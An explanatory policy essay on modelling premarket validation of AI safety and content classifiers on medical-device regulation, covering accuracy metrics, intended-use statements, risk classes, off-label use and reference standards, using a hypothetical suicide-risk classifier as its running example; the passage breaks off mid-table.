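# Premarket validation of AI safety and content classifiers on the model of diagnostic device regulation

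## How medical tests are cleared and what AI classifiers do

A medical test sorts people into those who probably have a condition and those who probably do not. Before a company can sell any but the simplest tests, regulators in the United States and Europe require it to state what the test is for and show that it is accurate enough for that purpose. In this process, called premarket review, regulators examine the evidence and either grant permission to sell the test, called clearance, or refuse it. Once the test is on sale, the company must keep reporting errors.

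An AI classifier does a comparable job on content. It is software that sorts text, images or other material into categories, usually "flag" and "do not flag". Companies use classifiers to stop chatbots from explaining how to make a nerve agent, to find illegal pictures among website uploads, and to help universities detect essays written by AI. An abused child may go unprotected because a classifier missed a picture, or an honest student may lose a degree over a wrong flag. Usually, though, no regulator reviews the evidence before a developer (the firm that builds the classifier) sells it or a deployer (the firm that runs it on a service, often the same one) switches it on. Premarket validation would add a review at that point, modelled on the one for medical tests.

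### Three kinds of classifier

Some classifiers screen an AI model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic introduced one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025 and deployed it that May on its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as ordinary chemistry homework (permitted) and the synthesis of chemical weapons (forbidden). A language model then generates many example prompts and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier scores the user's prompt and another scores the model's answer as it is generated. If either score passes a set level, the system stops the exchange.

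Online platforms use classifiers to find material that breaks the law or their own rules. One example is Google's Content Safety API, which Google also offers to other organisations. A platform submits an image, and the classifier returns a score that reflects how likely the image is to show child sexual abuse. Human reviewers can then look at the most likely cases first.

People often confuse AI classifiers with hash matching, an older and simpler technique. Hash-matching software, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best known, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) from each uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints from files that human reviewers have already judged illegal. The better systems still recognise a picture after someone has resized or recompressed it, but they find only copies of listed pictures and miss new ones. A classifier estimates whether a picture that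 no reviewer has seen belongs to the forbidden category, and it will sometimes make errors that nobody can predict from a list. A regulator would therefore need an accuracy study to assess a classifier, whereas for hash matching it would mostly want to know who compiled the list and how often different pictures produce the same fingerprint.

Detectors of AI-generated material try to establish where something came from, regardless of its content. Turnitin, whose software universities had long used to check essays for plagiarism, added a detector of AI writing in 2023. Using only the submitted text, the software divides it into overlapping segments, scores each one, and reports the share that a machine probably wrote. Watermarking systems such as Google's SynthID instead hide a statistical signal in text or images as a model generates them, and a matching detector later looks for that signal.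 This works well for material from models that apply the watermark but can't identify material from other models, so institutions that want to check essays from any source use classifiers instead.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the effect of rarity

Medicine has standard terms for the mistakes a test makes, and they apply unchanged to classifiers. Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 100 posts, 10 of which are harmful, and the classifier flags 18.

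| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it leaves alone, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%, and always equals one minus the specificity. Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive, here 10%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 9 of 18. Half the flags are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

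The four figures are tied together by a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Low prevalence is the main reason a classifier's flags can be mostly wrong. If the same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is used on a service where 1 post in 1,000 is harmful, then 10,000 posts will include 10 harmful ones. The classifier will flag 9 of them, along with 999 of the 9,990 harmless posts. Of those 1,008 flags, less than 1% are correct. For half the flags to be correct again, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.09%. Accuracy on a test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on a service where almost none are. The same effect occurs when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

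Most classifiers produce a score and flag items that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the threshold, and a developer who reports only one of them can make that figure look as good as they like by moving the threshold.

### How a medical device reaches the American market

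In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests and much diagnostic software as medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency assigns each device to one of three classes by risk: class I (low), class II (moderate) or class III (high). Manufacturers in all three classes must register with the agency, maintain a quality management system and report adverse events. What they must prove before selling a device depends on its class, and most class I devices need no premarket review.

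Most class II devices go through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the governing statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended uses, technology and performance test results. Manufacturers seldom have to run a new clinical trial, so this route is quick and cheap but produces little clinical evidence. Lunde (2026) documents this for AI devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

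A manufacturer can submit a De Novo request for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence. If satisfied, it creates a new device type, to which later manufacturers can compare their own products. The agency usually writes "special controls" for such types, which are requirements that every later device of the type must meet. On November 30, 2026, for example, it published the formal classification of software that analyses pictures from swallowed camera capsules, a classification it had first applied almost three years earlier. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks that the special controls for this software address.

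Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list: 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) dates that version of the list to September 4, 2026, with the latest decision from June 29. The list undercounts AI devices because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the listed devices. Much of this software classifies images, either to mark a suspicious spot on a scan or to move an urgent scan to the top of the queue. The FDA authorized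 the first AI device on its list in 1995, so premarket review of classifiers is an old practice in this one field.

Mesko notes that none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. The record is therefore a limited guide to content classifiers, many of which are language models that a developer has retrained to give a label. Their output is as simple as a radiology flag, so a study can score it in the same way. But their input is far more varied than chest X-rays, since a user can type anything in any language and, unlike a patient having an X-ray, may be trying to evade the classifier.

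The FDA refused a petition, backed by the radiology software maker Harrison.ai, to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have judged for themselves how risky a device was and whether their plan for monitoring it after sale was proportionate to that risk. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the petitioners filed on October 22, 2025, the FDA received more than 45 comments, and it refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that most of the comments opposed the exemption.

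The reasons in the letter are directly relevant to content classifiers. The FDA argued that getting one device cleared does not show that a manufacturer can build the next one well, because each medical use needs its own data, expertise and method of determining the correct answer. Its evidence was a review of several years of successful applications under one product code. It had put every one of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers had already won authorization for similar software.

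The petitioners had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice the software's errors. The FDA rejected this too. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The argument that users will catch errors is even weaker for detectors of AI writing, because a teacher who receives a flagged essay has no comparable test to order. It is stronger for photo moderation, where a moderator can usually see what a flagged image shows.

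The rules for AI devices were still changing at the end of 2026. The FDA's system assumes that a product stays much the same after clearance, which is less true of software than of a scalpel. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a change control plan, which lists future updates and the tests that each must pass. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for public comment. The paper classifies risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans in fiscal 2027 to draft guidance on generative AI and to finalize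 guidance on AI devices that it first published as a draft in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes other recent FDA guidance, on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians, as somewhat deregulatory.

### What European law asks of a test

The European Union has a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples from the body such as blood or urine. It has applied since May 2022, with long transition periods for older products. For all but the lowest-risk tests, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has appointed to examine the evidence. That evidence must cover scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

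Scientific validity is the link between what a test measures and the condition of interest. A pregnancy test measures the hormone hCG, so the manufacturer must show that hCG is associated with pregnancy. Analytical performance is how accurately and consistently the product takes that measurement. The strip must reliably react to hCG at the stated concentration and give the same result twice on the same sample. Clinical performance is how well the results match people's actual condition when the intended users apply the test to the intended population. A strip that detects hCG perfectly in a laboratory can still give a false negative when a woman tests too early.

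American reviewers ask about much the same matters, but the European division is especially useful for classifiers because it separates failures that a single accuracy figure combines. For example, a detector of AI-written essays might rely on how predictable each word is. Its scientific validity depends on whether predictable wording is associated with machine authorship, which is doubtful for some writers because people working in a second language may also choose common words in common orders. Analytical performance would cover whether the detector gives a stable score when someone pastes the same essay from a PDF or cuts it to half the length. For clinical performance, the developer would have to show that the detector correctly distinguishes machine-written from human-written essays submitted by, say, first-year students at the universities that buy the product.

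The scientific validity of a classifier for illegal images is hardly in question, because the illegal content is in the image itself. The hard part is performing well on new material from real services. Scientific validity is less clear for a filter on an AI model, because whether a passage helps someone build a weapon depends on both the text and what the reader already knows.

### Where the idea of an FDA for AI comes from

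The lawyer Andrew Tutt gave the idea its name in a 2017 article, "An FDA for Algorithms". He compared complex algorithms with drugs because experts may be unable to tell from the design alone what either will do, and have to find out by trial. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by risk, set standards and demand disclosure. Developers of the most complex and dangerous algorithms would need approval before sale, and would have to show that their product was safe and effective for its intended use. The requirement to show effectiveness matters most for classifiers, because a filter that lets every weapons question through does no harm by itself and would pass a review that looked only for harm done by the product.

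Others took up the comparison after chatbots became popular, and mostly applied it to the largest models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government licence for deploying frontier models widely. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that premarket approval for algorithms would lead to "technological stagnation".

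The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, developed the analogy at length in "Safe before sale" (2023), which covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. The institute proposed that developers should have to prove that their models are safe, that regulators and outside evaluators should have access to models throughout development, and that models should have to pass approval gates before reaching the market.

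The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, discussed the FDA in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. The chapter *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) describes premarket notification similar to 510(k) as a possible model for AI systems of limited risk, though NTIA warned that it would probably burden developers and slow them down. The agency called the FDA's database of adverse incidents exemplary, but saw a risk that people would report too much unless the terms were carefully defined. It concluded that policymakers should consider both premarket review and later reporting, at least for high-risk systems.

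The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology firms, argued in an August 2024 report that the FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications, where an evaluator can check whether a product does what its maker says. With a foundation model, nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for. The institute took no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It put unusual weight on efficacy, which it thought AI policy had neglected in favour of safety, and on the evidence that companies produce only because a regulator demands it. It also noted that buyers often use AI systems on other people. This is true of nearly every content classifier. A platform or university buys it, and the people whose posts or essays it flags have no say in the choice.

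None of these four proposals is specifically about classifiers that detect content or guard AI models. The reasoning in the AI Now report nevertheless suits classifiers better than it suits the general-purpose models that dominated the debate, because a classifier has a stated task and a small set of possible outputs, and for many items an expert can say which output was right. The analogy is weak on enforcement. The FDA has power because a company cannot legally sell a new drug or most new tests without the agency's authorization, and AI Now found no equivalent requirement for AI companies. A developer that builds a filter for its own chatbot does not sell the filter, so a rule on sales would not cover it.

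Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying on May 6, 2026 that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the clause that bars reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

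That clause limits only what officials can do under the order, and Congress could still legislate. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). British law already provides for the accreditation of some tools that detect illegal content.

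## Deciding which classifiers need clearance and for what stated use

Before anyone can judge whether a classifier is accurate enough, its developer has to state what it is for. Device regulators call this statement the intended use. It covers what the product detects, in what material, for whom, and what people do with the result. It largely determines whether the product needs clearance and how demanding the review will be.

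The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (March 2026) is a useful model. It moved software that helps doctors detect skin cancer from class III to class II. The software analyses the optical or other physical properties of a skin lesion and returns a classification. The user is a physician trained in diagnosing skin cancer who already finds the lesion suspicious and wants more information. The physician may not treat the output as a diagnosis or use it to confirm one.

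This description determines most of the evidence that the FDA requires. Physicians choose which lesions to examine, so the manufacturer must test the software on lesions that such physicians would choose, including harmless ones that look like cancer. The manufacturer must also show that physicians classify lesions more accurately with the software than without it, because its purpose is to assist them. The software alone must reach at least 90% sensitivity for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. Some commenters wanted the FDA to also allow general screening and triage. The FDA replied that these were outside the approved uses and would need more data.

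### A vague and a precise statement

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that handles one million conversations a day. In 1 of every 1,000, the user is at imminent risk of suicide, which makes 1,000 truly positive conversations a day. A classifier flags conversations that suggest such a risk so that staff can read them. The product is hypothetical, but it will serve as the main example from here on. Its developer might describe it like this:

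> Detects users at risk of suicide.

Or like this:

> This classifier flags single conversations in English between an adult and a general-purpose chatbot in which the user expresses an intention to kill themselves within 24 hours. A trained reviewer reads every flagged conversation within ten minutes and decides what to do. It is not intended for predicting suicide in people who express no such intention, or for contacting emergency services without a reviewer's decision.

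The two statements call for very different studies.

| | Vague statement | Precise statement |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a flag correct | The user later attempts suicide, within some unstated period | The user expressed the intention in that conversation |
| What the developer must test on | Users of any age, language and service | English conversations between adults and general-purpose chatbots |
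| What follows a flag | Anything from a helpline number to a police visit | A trained reviewer reads the conversation |

To prove the vague claim, the developer would have to find out which users went on to attempt suicide, which few companies could do. Facebook has used software to look for suicidal posts since 2017, but a spokeswoman told the legal scholar Mason Marks that the company usually does not learn what happened after it alerted the emergency services, because responders keep that confidential. Suicidal thoughts are a poor substitute for outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (Marks, 2019) cites estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it.

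The precise claim is much easier to test, because qualified people can read a sample of conversations and decide which contain the stated intention. It also covers less, because a buyer learns how well the classifier finds people who announce a plan but learns nothing about people who have one and don't mention it.

The statement must also name the action that follows a flag. In the slides *Data Science Approaches to Assess Suicide Risk*, Simon, a researcher at Kaiser Permanente Washington, lists many things a platform could do after its software identifies a risk. These include showing users information about mental health services, starting a live chat, alerting a school, and notifying the police so that someone cannot buy a gun.

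Suppose the example classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Each day it will flag 900 of the 1,000 truly positive conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 others, so about 8% of its flags will be correct. If reviewers need two minutes per flagged conversation, the company will need about 45 of them working eight-hour shifts, which is expensive but feasible. If the company instead sent the police after every flag, officers would visit almost 10,000 people a day who were in no imminent danger. A regulator could reasonably use the same test results to clear the classifier for human review and refuse clearance for automatic police calls.

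If a classifier's statement of intended use is vague, a lenient regulator would probably let the developer run whichever study was easiest and then sell the product for every use the wording could cover. A developer can also narrow the statement until the product escapes review, while customers go on using it as before.

### Assigning risk classes

A regulator could adapt the FDA's three device classes to content classifiers by considering two kinds of error and whether a person catches them. A missed item leaves someone without the action that a flag would have triggered, while a false flag directs that action at someone who should have been left alone. The regulator could grade each harm as minor (an annoyance that is easy to undo), serious (such as the loss of a degree or a job) or grave (such as death, sexual abuse or detention).

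The regulator would then lower a grade by one step if a person will see the item before the harm occurs and can tell from it whether the classifier was right. The higher of the two resulting grades would set the class. Developers of class I products would register them and report errors. For class II, a reviewer would examine an accuracy study before release. For class III, the developer would also need evidence from a supervised trial about what happened to the people the classifier flagged or missed.

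| Product and use | Harm of a miss | Harm of a false flag | Check by a person | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-risk classifier that sends conversations to reviewers | Grave | Grave, lowered to serious | Reviewers read flagged conversations only | III |
| Detector of AI-written essays, used as evidence of misconduct | Minor | Serious | A teacher reads the essay but cannot tell who wrote it | II |
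| Filter that hides insults in a video game's chat | Minor | Minor | None | I |

The suicide-risk classifier falls into class III because of the cases it misses. Reviewers can correct a false flag, but nobody reads the roughly 989,000 conversations it leaves unflagged each day, which include those of 100 people at imminent risk. Doctors who use the skin-cancer software are better placed to catch a miss, because they have examined every lesion themselves and can still order a biopsy when the software finds nothing. The FDA relied heavily on this when it chose class II for that software. Even so, most members of its advisory panel thought there was too little information to set adequate controls, and some stressed the danger of false negatives.

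The class would change with the action. If the chatbot only displayed a crisis line's number after a flag, a miss would withhold a prompt to seek help, which is serious but less so than a missed rescue. A false flag would briefly puzzle the user. That version would fall into class II. Marks makes a similar distinction in answering Simon, who had compared false positives in suicide prediction to those of a car's blind-spot warning, where the driver waits a little and loses almost nothing. Marks accepts the comparison for a referral to counselling, but argues that it fails when the result is a police visit or forced hospital treatment, which can be traumatic and may increase the risk of suicide.

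In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) objects to classifying medical devices by stated use, because a manufacturer picks an existing product category and inherits its class, however new the technology is. Software that analyses snoring and software that assesses strokes are both in class II, and only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices Kim counted were in class III. Kim wants novelty and complexity to raise a product's class.

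This would not help much with sorting content classifiers, because nearly all of them are trained models that a reviewer cannot check by reading the code. Kim's complaint about broad categories is more useful. A single category for "content moderation software" would put the insult filter and the suicide-risk classifier together, so a regulator should grade each stated use separately.

### Off-label use

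Doctors often prescribe a drug for a condition other than the one the regulator approved it for. This is called off-label use, and it can happen with software too. Kim's example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which the FDA cleared to notify physicians of scans that may show a stroke, so that they read those first. Kim argues that if doctors notice its notifications are usually right, they may come to rely on it for the diagnosis itself, although nobody has tested it for that.

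A classifier can perform very badly outside its intended use. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (October 2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues gave five language models descriptions of cases along with a rule, and asked whether each case complied. The rules came from 20 areas, including data protection law, financial regulation and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. The four general-purpose models answered correctly 90.3% to 91.9% of the time. The fifth model was Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations for 14 fixed categories of unsafe content. It scored 51.1%, barely better than chance.

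Llama Guard answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases. About half the cases were violations, so it caught at most about 3% of them. Yet it nearly always returned a properly formed verdict, and a customer who used it in a compliance system would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

Sadhu and colleagues replaced the 14 categories in Llama Guard's prompt with a single new one containing the text of the rule. Meta had not trained Llama Guard for this task, and they attribute the low score to that mismatch. The experiment is therefore a good illustration of off-label use. It is a poor measure of Llama Guard's quality and does not show that specialised safety classifiers are worse than general models at the tasks they were trained for.

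The general models' high scores also call for some caution. When the researchers deleted the rule, the accuracy of each of these models changed by less than four percentage points, so the models evidently judged most cases from the facts alone. The standard prompt also cut rules off after 300 characters, so the important clause was sometimes missing.

Some developers advertise classifiers as able to enforce any policy a customer writes. No study can cover every possible policy, so the intended use would have to name the kinds of policy the developer tested. A reviewer could also repeat the deletion test, which removes the policy and checks whether the verdicts change. This test requires no correct answers. If the verdicts rarely change, a high accuracy score is weak evidence that the product will follow a new policy.

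The suicide-risk classifier would be used off-label if a university bought it to scan student emails, or if a service short of reviewers forwarded its flags directly to the police. Medicine tolerates much off-label use because a licensed doctor takes responsibility for each patient, and because it is sometimes the only way to treat people, such as children, on whom trials are impractical. A platform's product manager has no comparable licence or duty. It would therefore make sense to treat a deployer that goes beyond the stated use as the developer of a new product, with the same duty to prove that it works.

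### Classifiers built and used in-house

Many of the most important classifiers are never sold. Anthropic built classifiers to guard its own models, and Facebook built its own for suicide detection. Medicine has a close parallel in laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its requirements. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased out this leniency over four years.

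On March 31, 2025, a federal district court in Texas vacated the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The judge read the legal definition of a device as covering physical products and held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. Congress had regulated laboratories separately, through the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

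The ruling interprets one statute and would not stop Congress from writing a new one for AI classifiers. It does suggest that a legislature should not borrow the language of product sales and rely on courts to extend it to tools that a company uses but does not sell. The duty to obtain clearance would have to begin when a company first uses a classifier on the public.

There are reasons to review in-house tools less strictly, since the developer knows its own users, can fix faults quickly, and has no customer to mislead. But a wrong flag harms a person just as much when the platform wrote the classifier itself. The medical exemption also leaves some outside oversight in place, because the 1988 law requires laboratories to hold certificates and undergo inspection. Inspectors check whether a laboratory measures things reliably, though not whether its results are clinically meaningful. No American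 agency inspects platforms' moderation departments in this way, so a similar exemption for classifiers would leave in-house tools with no outside check. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt in-house tools in classes I and II and review those in class III.

### When is suicide detection a medical device?

An early dispute over whether device law already covers some content classifiers concerned Facebook's system for detecting suicide risk. The company first searched for keywords, but this produced too many false positives, such as jokes about homework making people want to kill themselves. It then trained a model on posts that users had reported and on its moderators' decisions about them. The software scored posts and comments, reviewers read the high-scoring ones, and a specialised team could ask the police or other responders to check on the person. By late 2018, the system had led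 to at least 3,500 of these checks worldwide.

Marks argued that a system trained in this way may only predict what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), he contrasts Facebook with medical researchers, who can check patients' records for a later suicide attempt. As an example of the consequences of mistakes, Advisory Board (2019) describes how police made a woman go to hospital for screening after Facebook contacted them about a flagged post, although she said she was not having suicidal thoughts.

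Marks proposed that the FDA regulate suicide prediction tools as software-based medical devices, according to *Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*, a summary of his December 2018 article in the Washington Post. He also argued that Facebook was practising medicine. These two concerns would fall to different regulators, because the FDA oversees medical products while the states license the people who practise medicine. CBS News reported that two other researchers, Ian Barnett and John Torous, called for the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent.

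Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, replied that Facebook was finding people in an emergency, not diagnosing or treating them. A worried friend who calls the police does the same, and nobody applies medical regulation to friends. Friends also miss people and raise false alarms, so the software would only have to be somewhat better than friends to be worth having.

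Whether a classifier is legally a device depends on its intended use. Federal law defines a device partly as something "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in preventing disease. A claim that a classifier identifies people with suicidal depression would fit that definition quite well. A claim that it finds messages announcing a suicide, so that someone can send help, fits Toomey's description better. Marks wrote in 2019 that the FDA and the other relevant American agencies had so far shown little or no interest.

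The two disagreed less about evidence than it seems. Toomey also wanted data on suicide outcomes, but did not think Facebook should have to wait for them. His comparison with friends and bystanders suggests a sensible study, similar to what the FDA asks of makers of skin-cancer software. It would test whether the service finds more people in danger, with fewer false alarms, when it has the classifier than when it relies on user reports alone.

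The FDA's recent policy makes it somewhat less likely that device law will fill the gap. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also excluded certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on January 6, 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither guidance document specifically mentions AI. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard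 Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

The suicide-risk classifier would not fit either exclusion well. Its users are a platform's reviewers, who may not be health professionals and have only minutes to act. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use and references to disease among the features that can still bring software under FDA oversight. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2026) likewise advises developers of wellness products to avoid claims about specific diseases. So a company that sold the classifier to clinics to identify depressed patients would probably need clearance, while the FDA might never contact a chatbot company that ran the same model for "user safety". A requirement written for classifiers could avoid this inconsistency by depending on how much harm errors would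 cause, whether or not the purpose counts as medical.

### Free-speech limits on a mandate

In the United States, a rule about how platforms moderate content would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The government may not interfere with those choices simply because it would prefer a different balance of views.

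Suppose a platform bans "hateful" posts and builds a classifier to find them. To judge the classifier's accuracy, a regulator needs a definition of "hateful." If the regulator uses its own definition, it replaces the platform's editorial judgment with the government's. Using the platform's definition avoids that problem, but the platform would still need official permission to edit its own pages as it wanted.

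A rule about accuracy claims for commercial products is easier to defend. If a vendor advertises that its classifier finds 95% of hateful posts under a published definition, the government can ask for proof without deciding what anyone should publish. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and platforms could still moderate however they liked.

This reply has limits, because punishing a false claim, as laws against deceptive advertising already do, is less intrusive than banning a sale until an official approves it. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not prohibit certain health claims for dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would keep consumers from being misled. A court might similarly prefer a label showing a classifier's measured error rates to a ban on selling it. A rule on sales would also,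 again, not cover in-house classifiers.

The objection is strongest for classifiers that enforce a platform's own views about acceptable speech, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves a language model to decide what is hateful. The objection is much weaker for the suicide-risk classifier, which sends private conversations to staff who may call for help and does not select or arrange posts for an audience. Requiring that classifier to work is closer to ordinary product safety regulation than to regulating how a newspaper is edited.

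## Establishing the correct answer for each test item

A developer cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity without knowing which test items are truly positive. Diagnostic researchers call the method for determining this the reference standard. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. The standard must classify the condition as present or absent in every case, without using the new test's result.

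For a breast lump, the usual reference standard is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue. Doctors do not biopsy people who seem healthy, so researchers follow them over time and count them as healthy if no cancer appears within a set period. A third option is a panel of experts who read the same scan. The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images lists all three and calls the experts "clinical truthers". Any of these methods can be wrong. The FDA warns, for example, about patients whom researchers record as healthy after one examination and never check again.

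### When no reference standard is perfect

The FDA's advice depends on how good a reference standard the manufacturer can get. If a good standard exists but is too expensive to use on every case, the manufacturer can apply a cheaper method to all the cases and the good standard to a subset, then correct the estimates statistically. The subset must include some cases where the new test and the cheaper method agreed, because both may be wrong.

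If no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one by writing criteria, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. For example, no single test settles whether a patient has lupus, so researchers apply criteria that rheumatologists have published. The product's label should describe any standard constructed this way.

If even that is impossible, the manufacturer should compare the new test with some other method and report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". These are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity. They have different names so that buyers know the other method may be wrong, and that both methods may be wrong even when they agree.

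### Provenance, law and policy

Detectors of AI-written text are the easiest case, because the developer can make the test set and know every answer. Students write some essays under supervision, language models generate others on the same questions, and the developer records which is which, so nobody has to judge who wrote an essay by reading it.

The correct answer is no longer certain when a person and a model write an essay together. One student might write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar, while another writes every sentence from a chatbot's outline. The developer can still log exactly what happened, but someone must decide which of these essays count as positive, and that decision should be in the statement of intended use. For a university that allows grammar tools but forbids generated passages, a positive could be any essay in which a model composed at least one whole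 paragraph. The developer would then produce mixed essays on both sides of that threshold, because a test set without them would make the detector look better than it is.

The correct answer is harder to establish for legal categories. Under British law, an act is terrorism only if its purpose includes advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In *R v Gul* (2013), a man who had posted videos of attacks on coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan argued that the attackers were resisting an invasion. The UK Supreme Court held that the definition covered such attacks, but expressed concern about how broad it was.

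The correct label depends on context as much as on the definition. The same video of an execution may be propaganda on a supporter's account and evidence in a human rights archive. Labellers should therefore see the caption, the account and the surrounding posts, even if the classifier receives only the file. Without that context, the classifier will get some items wrong, and the study should count those errors because they would harm real users.

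Only a court can say authoritatively whether something is illegal, and no court will rule on thousands of test items. The developer therefore needs specialists to label the items by applying written guidance, and their labels are a constructed standard in the FDA's sense. The law also limits who may hold images of child abuse, as the consultancy PUBLIC points out in *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), a report for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Under the illustrative audit questions in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), a developer would score five points for validating its labels through repeated checks by a diverse group of moderators and one point for limited checks.

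For a policy category such as "hateful", the correct answer depends on the rulebook. One platform bans a slur outright, while another allows members of the targeted group to use it about themselves, so the same post can be positive under the first platform's rules and negative under the second's. A reference standard for such a category must name the rulebook and its version. Even then, labellers use their own judgment where the rules have gaps.

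### How wrong labels distort the results

Suppose the developer of the suicide-risk classifier assembles 1,000 conversations, of which 100 truly contain a stated intention to die within 24 hours. The labellers recognise 90 of these and wrongly mark 18 of the other 900 as positive. The classifier flags exactly the right 100.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all truly positive) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
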